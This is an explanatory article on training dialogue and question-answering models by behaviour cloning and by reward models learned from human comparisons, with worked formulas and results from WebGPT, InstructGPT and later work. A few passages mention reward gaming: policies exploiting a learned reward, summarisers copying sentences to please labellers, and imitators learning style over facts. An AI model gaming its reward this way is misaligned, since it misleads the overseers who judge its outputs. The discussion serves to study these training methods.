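# Reward modelling and behaviour cloning in training dialogue and question-answering models

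## Demonstrations, comparisons and the models trained on them

Behaviour cloning and reward modelling are two methods of training a language model on data from people. In behaviour cloning (BC), people write answers and the model learns to produce answers like theirs. In reward modelling, people judge which of two answers is better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Many chat and question-answering systems have gone through some version of both, in that order. The methods need different work from people and make different answers more likely, so it matters how much each contributes to a finished system's quality.

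### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A whole answer therefore has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens:

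π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.09.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the product of a language model's next-token probabilities to treat the model as a policy. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a policy gives a probability to each action available in a situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. Behaviour cloning and training against a reward model both shift probability from some answers to others, but they differ in what determines which answers gain probability.

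Pretraining sets a model's initial probabilities by teaching it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on the subject, Lambert gives two models the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both correctly name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, then runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

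OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced the problem to GPT-3's training objective. The model had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and nothing in that objective favoured doing what a user asked. OpenAI described its further training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompts alone. The experiments behind the announcement support this reading. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the outputs of a further-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so changing which answers were probable mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size.

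### Two kinds of human data

To make a demonstration, a person writes an answer to a prompt. If the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, the person might write, "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the red, so blue light reaches us from all over the sky." The training record is the prompt plus that sentence, and the model learns to give the sentence a high probability.

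For a comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, usually both from models, and marks the better one. In Lambert's example for this prompt, one answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the record holds the prompt, both answers and the choice. Because the annotator only ranks the answers, both may be poor. A demonstration provides one complete answer but no information about how much worse another would have been.

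Demonstrations can also cover more than the final text. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project, trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each demonstration included every command a person issued, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage, and the answer they then wrote.

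In WebGPT, a demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. Comparisons were only somewhat faster, mostly because of the procedure labellers followed. They read both answers with their references, and the full procedure also had them rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well each claim was supported, though many of these steps were optional most of the time. Training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equal. The project gathered about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, or roughly 1,550 and 3,600 hours of work at those averages.

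Comparisons in other tasks take very different amounts of effort. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a typical judgement took three to five seconds. Labellers can also use one reading of an answer for several comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The effort a comparison takes depends mainly on how hard the answers are to check, and long factual answers are hard to check.

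Comparisons are also noisy. In WebGPT, two labellers agreed 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues report almost the same figure for theirs. Labellers choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

### KL divergence and win rates

Developers usually limit how far training may move a policy from its starting point, called the reference policy. They usually measure this movement by KL divergence. To compute it, they sample answers from the new policy, divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

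Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each of them 50%. After training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Moving A to 100% would give ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for this reference. If A had only a 1% probability under the reference, moving it to 90% would give 3.8 nats, because KL divergence grows quickly when training makes a rare answer common. KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one, because swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. For real answers, the logarithms add up token by token. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning on their largest model at about 12 nats per episode, where an episode is one whole session of browsing and answering.

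Researchers mostly report results as win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer to another's, with ties counted as half. Reward models, on the other hand, produce scores, and the logistic function connects the two. If answer A scores s(A) and answer B scores s(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

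| Score difference | Predicted win rate for the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Conversely, a win rate p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A score difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Adding five to every score changes no prediction, so a score doesn't show how good an answer is without another score to compare it with.

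Converting preference rates into scores makes it possible to compare systems that were never judged against each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared their models' summaries with those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human ones 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. Relative to the human summaries, those rates are scores of +0.45 and −0.28. The gap of 0.73 predicts that judges would prefer the smaller model's summaries in about 67% of direct comparisons with the larger model's. This prediction assumes that a single scale can describe the judges' preferences. No set of scores can do so if judges prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for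 its brevity.

### The three-stage sequence and where it came from

Ouyang and colleagues gave the standard sequence its best-known form in InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. Starting from GPT-3, they went through three stages:

1. Labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model on them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a name that covers the same procedure whoever or whatever wrote the target answers. BC is the case in which people did.
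2. Labellers ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to give the preferred answers higher scores.
3. The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which the researchers collected no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the score, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the SFT model.

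The last two stages together are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

SFT comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes a model whose search queries were malformed before SFT. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. After SFT, the same reward began to work. WebGPT needed demonstrations for a similar reason, since a pretrained model could not have learned the browser's command format from ordinary text. Nakano and colleagues also collected comparisons, arguing that training on demonstrations does not directly optimise answer quality and would be unlikely to get far beyond human performance.

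Instead of the third stage, a developer can leave the policy unchanged, draw n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward-model score (best-of-n). Another option is to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers also repeat the sequence. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams keep updating the preference data and the reward model in production.

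The method began outside language. Christiano and colleagues scaled up earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. They wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human body. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and added the KL penalty. With 5,000 comparisons they got good results at continuing text in a requested style. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a problem with the data.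 They sent comparisons out in large batches, trained labellers closely and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. They also started from a policy already trained on human-written summaries, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same steps to the mix of requests sent to a commercial service.

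### Practice in late 2026

SFT still comes first, but training on preferences is now one stage among several. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the change through published recipes. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, mostly written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and then a small stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that stage a program checks the answer, such as a mathematical result, so no reward model is needed. The stage has since grown much larger. OpenAI reported that the whole InstructGPT procedure used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.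 Some developers skip human preferences entirely, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that it does so because a program can check every prompt in the training set. Others finish by distilling several specialist models into one, as in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

Open-ended conversation has no such checker, so training for it still uses a reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage sequence at Amazon that starts with SFT, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use, and ends with RLHF. The team put RLHF last because a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily than a program's check, and a late stage limits the time it has to do so. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test, judged by another language model, from 39% to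 53%. The team commissioned no new human annotation; it took its SFT answers from public datasets and its reward model from an open release. Contrary to the general trend, SFT was the largest single use of compute the team could account for, at about 832 node-days.

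## How behaviour cloning works

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a model to imitate people by predicting the answers they wrote. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat these demonstrations as samples from an expert policy, which is the probability that the people writing answers would give each possible answer to a prompt. We can observe only the answers they wrote, not the probabilities, so BC adjusts the model's weights to make those answers as probable as possible.

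### The loss and one training step

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y of n tokens, the BC loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

L(x, y) = −log π(y | x) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 has a loss of 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 2.41 nats. An answer the model was certain to give would have a loss of zero.

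The model reads the prompt, but developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, because otherwise the model would also learn to write users' questions. *Aegis* (2025), which is about tracing errors in systems of several models, does this with a mask that multiplies each answer token's term by 1 and every other token's term by 0. In a conversation, the mask also removes the user's later turns.

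In each training step, software runs a batch of prompts and demonstrated answers through the model and records the probability the model gives each demonstrated token, based on the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. The software then computes how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The model generates no text during training, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

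Suppose the demonstrated token at one position has a probability of 0.2 and two alternatives have 0.5 and 0.3. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. The step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. With an exaggerated step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. If the demonstrated token already had a probability of 0.9, its score would rise by only 0.1. Most of the change therefore comes from tokens to which the model gave low probabilities, whether or not they matter to the answer's quality. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a modified loss for reasoning problems, argues against imitating every token of an expert's solution uniformly when other solutions are possible.

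### Why a clone copies frequencies

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the demonstrators give answer y. Averaging over answers drawn from p, the loss splits into two parts:

average of −log π(y | x) = average of −log p(y | x) + average of log [p(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how varied they are and isn't affected by training the model. The second term is the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. Minimising the loss therefore minimises this divergence, which reaches zero only when the model gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. In practice the dataset is a finite sample of p, and training for too many passes can make the model fit that sample too closely.

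Behaviour cloning averages the loss over the demonstrators' answers, not the model's. If the model gives almost no probability to something people write, the loss becomes very large. A bad answer that nobody wrote raises the loss only by taking probability away from the answers people did write.

Suppose demonstrators give one of three answers to a prompt: a good one 20% of the time, a fair one 30% and a poor one 50%. A perfect clone gives the same answers at the same rates, and its loss equals the entropy of that distribution, 1.03 nats. A model that gives the good answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1% has a loss of 3.69 nats, even though users would prefer it. Behaviour cloning would train this better model back towards the demonstrators' rates.

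Changing how the software picks answers doesn't help in this case. If it always picks the most probable answer, users get the poor one every time. Lowering the temperature, a common sampling setting, favours probable answers. At a temperature of 0.5, applied to whole answers, the clone gives the poor answer 66% of the time and the good one 11%. The same setting would help if the good answer were the most common one, as one might hope with careful writers. Real answers can be worded in many ways, so the most probable text may not belong to the most common kind of answer.

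The demonstrations are not labelled as good or poor. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), contrasted imitation with learning from preferences, which also contain information about what not to do. A later section covers optimising the same three answers for reward.

### Compounding errors

The best-known objection to BC comes from robotics and control. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Policies violate this assumption because their actions affect their later inputs. If a cloned driver drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera shows a view that is missing from the training data because the human driver kept to the middle. The clone is then more likely to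 make another mistake.

Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps while it is on the expert's path, and never returns to the path after a mistake. On average, it spends about 4.9 steps off the path in a 100-step episode and about 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off the path. A clone that recovered immediately would average 0.1 mistakes in the shorter episode and 0.2 in the longer one.

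Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that, in general, a policy with an error rate of ε on the expert's states can incur up to T²ε in extra task loss over T steps. Some tasks reach this quadratic growth. The extra loss grows only in proportion to T if the policy's error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss. Their remedy, DAgger, addresses the first condition. The expert labels each state the learner visits with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. They tested it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

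Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that much of the problem lies in how earlier work measured error. They analysed BC with the log-probability loss, the one language models use. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's expected reward − clone's expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

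Here n is the number of demonstrated episodes, R is the largest total reward an episode can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Episode length doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof is based on whole episodes instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert pass through the same states. The probability that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and demonstrations alone are enough to estimate it. Minimising the log-probability loss lowers that probability as n grows, and an episode without disagreement earns the same reward as the expert.

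The result depends on three conditions. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the episode is, as when a grader marks a finished answer right or wrong. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. The model must be able to represent the expert exactly. If the expert's responses vary, as people's do, the guarantee improves more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the gap can take four times as many. The guarantee still doesn't depend on episode length if the total reward is bounded.

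In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps. The clone's shortfall barely changed with length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. In a third task, a small GPT-2 model had to close nested brackets in the right order, and the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, and a measure of the expert network's complexity grew as well. That explanation is plausible, but the shortfall still grew with length in the task closest to language.

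Two later results limit where the reply applies. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the model can represent the expert. They found cases where the available models include a good one, but next-token training picks one whose error grows with sequence length. Any training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case, including those used in methods like DAgger.

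Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied demonstrators who sometimes slip. If the goal is to match the expert without the slips, the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs can grow exponentially with episode length. This number closely tracks how rare slip-free episodes are. At a slip rate of 1%, about 37% of 100-step episodes are slip-free, but only about one in 23,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Asking the same imperfect expert what to do in states the learner has reached avoids the exponential growth. The exponential growth does not contradict the results of Foster and colleagues, who compare the clone with the demonstrators as they are, slips included.

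### Single answers, conversations and browsing agents

For a single answer, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Foster and colleagues apply their theorem to this case. Its conditions on reward and parameter sharing are met, because a judgement of the whole answer is a bounded reward and a transformer shares its parameters across tokens. The condition that the model can represent the writers' behaviour is doubtful, because the writers may have relied on knowledge the model lacks. Foster and colleagues expect that when long generated text degrades, the cause is an ordinary learning problem, such as architecture or optimisation, and not a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. On this evidence, compounding errors are a weak reason to expect BC to fail on answers of a few hundred tokens.

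The effect of errors is harder to predict in a long conversation. The user reacts to what the model wrote, so one odd answer can lead to a dialogue unlike any in the demonstrations. But users also correct mistakes, which makes recovery easier, and a demonstrator can write the next reply to a conversation that a model has already derailed. Neither the robotics experiments nor those of Foster and colleagues involved conversations, so how much errors compound in them still has to be measured.

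The objection applies most strongly to browsing agents. One wrong click loads a page that no demonstrator visited, and a task can take dozens of steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that a policy with low imitation error can still fail when it acts, because the demonstrations may not cover the states it reaches. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) applies the quadratic bound to language-model agents and has a stronger model correct the first error in each of the student model's attempts.

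Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, tested a related method on web tasks. They first trained small models by BC on a stronger model's successful sessions. The small models then attempted the tasks, and the stronger model found the earliest mistake in each failed session and rewrote the steps from there. Training on these corrections raised success rates by about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over baselines that included BC.

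Compounding may explain only part of that gain, because the new method also outperformed other ways of having a teacher edit the student's failures. It has the teacher write in the student's style and gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely. Ishmam and Marino had found that under the ordinary loss, the action tokens that fix a failure contributed only a few percent of the total, and most of the loss came from the unfamiliar wording of the teacher's reasoning.

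### Imitating a stronger model

The web agents learned from another model's sessions, so their training is SFT but not BC in the sense used here, although Ishmam and Marino call it behaviour cloning. The student model learns to match how often the teacher model gives each answer, rather than how often people do. A large model can also supply far more answers than paid writers can.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied how much a weaker model gains this way. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT, mostly conversations that users had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tests of factual knowledge gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual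 questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | ChatGPT data in the style of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer matched the first in this way 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers without expertise or much time were rating style and missing factual errors. Every demonstration shows the style, so a model can learn it from relatively few, whereas a fact about one topic may appear once or never.

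Some of the drop from 17 to 10 may reflect format more than lost knowledge. The benchmark counts only exact matches, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data clashes with the tests. The gains in the last column come from training on about 6,000 short questions and answers, so imitation did help where the data matched the task. The finding is mainly about broad imitation with limited data and a weak starting model. Since then, developers have routinely trained models on model-written answers, as with Tülu 3.

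### Filtering the demonstrations

Developers can also discard some answers before training. If they remove the poor answers from the three-answer example, 40% of the remaining answers are good and 60% are fair, and a perfect clone copies those rates. If they keep only the good answers, the clone always gives a good one. The loss is unchanged, but the dataset now reflects somebody's judgement of quality. Hiring careful writers has a similar effect, though developers make that choice before any answers exist.

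Papers often call this behaviour cloning too. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) trains a model to compose reasoning problems. It keeps only the teacher model's sessions whose final problem passes an automatic check, and calls training on these sessions behavioural cloning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, separates two sources of such data: successful sessions by a stronger model, and output from the model being trained. Training on only the model's own successes is called rejection fine-tuning. This method needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and Ishmam and Marino note that a model with 4 billion parameters often lacks that ability on realistic web tasks.

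Filtered SFT therefore lies between pure imitation and optimisation for reward. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Qin and Springenberg showing that SFT on selected answers maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective in which only a few answers earn a reward. Jiang and colleagues also write ordinary SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward of 1 / π(y | x) for the demonstrated answer and zero for every other answer, even a better one. If the model gives the demonstrated answer 1% of the time, the reward for it is 100, which exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample it.

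## How a reward model is trained from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from the behaviour cloning (BC) model, which can already process the kind of text to be scored. They change its last layer so that it returns one number for a prompt and an answer.

### From language model to scorer

For each token it reads, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that describes the token in its context. An output layer then turns the hidden state into a raw score for every token that could come next. The largest model that Askell and colleagues trained has 52 billion parameters, 8,192 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

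Nakano and colleagues removed this output layer from their BC model and trained the network to produce a single number instead. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives code for the usual replacement, a layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds the results. For the 52-billion-parameter model, this layer has about 8,000 new weights, and all the other weights come from the existing network. The new layer uses only the last token's hidden state, because a language model processes text from left to right and only that hidden state is computed from the whole answer.

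In WebGPT, the reward model's input was the question, the answer and the references quoted to support the answer. It did not include the browsing steps, so the score did not depend on how the search was done.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The scores get their meaning from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

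P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so Lambert writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), the logistic function that links score differences to win rates. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice:

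L = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 73%. The loss depends on which answer the labeller actually prefers. Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each answer, so its loss is the average of the loss if A is preferred and the loss if B is preferred.

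| Labeller's verdict | Loss | Score difference after one step |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | 1.54 |
| B is better | 1.31 | −0.46 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The last column shows the effect of adjusting the two scores directly, with an exaggerated step size of 1. Each score moves in proportion to the error in the predicted probability. A vote for A, the outcome the model predicted, moves each score by 0.27, while a vote for B moves each by 0.73 and reverses their order.

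If many labellers judged this pair and 73% of them chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a score difference of about 1. Disagreement among labellers therefore determines how large the gaps between scores become. If every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching a minimum. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a model can become overconfident, and developers often train for only one pass over the data.

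Labellers often record how much better an answer is, which the basic loss ignores. Lambert describes how Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score difference. If two answers were rated 5 and 2, the margin was 3, and the loss stayed high until the gap between their scores exceeded 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it helped less at larger scale. Nakano and colleagues collected ratings on a five-step scale but merged "much better" with "better". They also trained the reward model to predict some of the labellers' other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

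### Scores within one prompt

Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on the differences between those answers' scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change any predicted preference, even if the constant varies between prompts.

A score of 3 for an answer about the sky and 1 for an answer about taxes doesn't show that the first answer is better. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it produces some offset between the scores for the two topics, but no comparison in the data corrects that offset.

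Best-of-n ranks answers to a single prompt, so differences in scores between prompts don't affect it. Choosing training examples by score across a whole dataset is riskier because, Lambert warns, it can favour easy prompts. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the five highest-scoring answers include two to one prompt and none to another.

### Accuracy and disagreement between labellers

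The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Nakano and colleagues trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4. At those rates, doubling the data raises accuracy about as much as making the model 20 times larger.

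A reward model's accuracy cannot reach 100% when the labels conflict. WebGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. A reward model's accuracy can exceed these rates, because a model trained on many people's labels can learn the majority view, while any one labeller sometimes departs from it.

How much higher a model can score depends on how the disagreements are spread across pairs. If each labeller independently departs from the majority on 16% of pairs, two labellers agree 73% of the time, and a model that always predicts the majority view matches 84% of individual labels. If labellers were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but no model could match more than 73% of individual labels. Ignoring ties, the ceiling for data like WebGPT's is somewhere between 73% and 84%.

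More recent models have not scored far above this range on human judgements. The reward models in *R-Align* (2026) scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. HelpSteer3 differs from WebGPT's data, so this is only weak evidence that the labels are the main limit.

A reward model that is only moderately accurate on single pairs can still be good enough to compare whole systems, because many of its errors cancel out in an average. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data, and it predicted well how often people would prefer best-of-n answers to the BC model's answers.

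### Pretraining on public votes and edits

Comparisons are expensive to collect, so Askell and colleagues tested whether public data could replace some of them. They added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on the final comparisons. The pairs for this stage came from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as suspected vandalism. Each dataset had millions of pairs, while the final tasks had thousands or tens of thousands.

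They tested the result on seven tasks: judging summaries, choosing sensible continuations of a description, and five sets of ethical questions. With 500 pairs from the task being tested, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less.

The format of the public data also affected final accuracy. In the ranked format, the model learned to score the better text, A, above the worse text, B. In the binary format, each pair became two comparisons, and the model learned to score A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". With 500 pairs, binary pretraining gave a final accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than ranked pretraining, and with 5,000 pairs, about 2 points higher.

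Their explanation is that ranked training orders all texts by one website's scale of quality. If the next task orders texts quite differently, training has to undo the old order first. Binary training compares two labels on the same text, so it fixes the order of different texts less rigidly. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation. The evidence for dialogue is indirect, though, because only the summary task used people's comparisons of whole pieces of writing.

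The choice of starting model also affects how well a reward model performs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models on the same two preference datasets. On mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, seemingly because Qwen's skill at mathematics carried over. For every starting model, training on both datasets gave better average results than training on either alone.

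### What Bradley–Terry assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score that holds for all raters, which restricts the preferences it can describe. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It treats any remaining disagreement as random noise, independent from one judgement to the next.

Pooling raters with different tastes breaks the first assumption. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, and each group's own preferences fit Bradley–Terry. The first group scores a short answer at 2, a medium one at 0 and a long one at −2, and the second group's scores are the reverse. In the pooled data, the short answer beats the medium one 58% of the time, and the medium one beats the long one just as often. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that the short answer beats the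 long one 65% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. The pooled scores show a mild preference for short answers, even though every rater strongly prefers either short or long ones.

Pooling comparisons from different raters can even create a cycle. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the Bradley–Terry model fits their pooled comparisons best when all three answers have the same score.

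The noise isn't independent either. In WebGPT, 5 of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so one person's habits could recur in thousands of labels. Raters also share habits, such as favouring long or flattering answers. More labels from the same people reduce random error but not these shared habits, which a reward model learns to treat as signs of quality.

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how best to collect and use feedback on subjective matters. One newer approach is to specify whose preferences the reward model should apply. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does this by putting a few example comparisons into the model's input, so different examples lead to different scores without retraining.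 With more examples, accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%.

The method also outputs a measure of confidence and penalises predictions that go beyond the evidence. At the strongest penalty they tried, the ideal prediction for a recorded choice is 67% with one example and 94% with 16. The ordinary loss would push the prediction towards 100% in both cases.

Another objection is that people comparing short clips of behaviour may judge them by something other than total reward, the basis most earlier work assumed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a wall in one clip and escaping a crash with a scrape in the other. The first car has lost no reward yet, but people would probably prefer the second. In a simple grid world, a model based on regret, meaning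 how far each action falls short of the best one available, predicted human choices better than a model based on total reward.

For complete answers to the same prompt, the two models give the same predictions, because both answers start from the same point and nothing follows them. The objection does apply to a reply in the middle of a conversation, where a clarifying question may be of little use in itself but lead to a better answer later.

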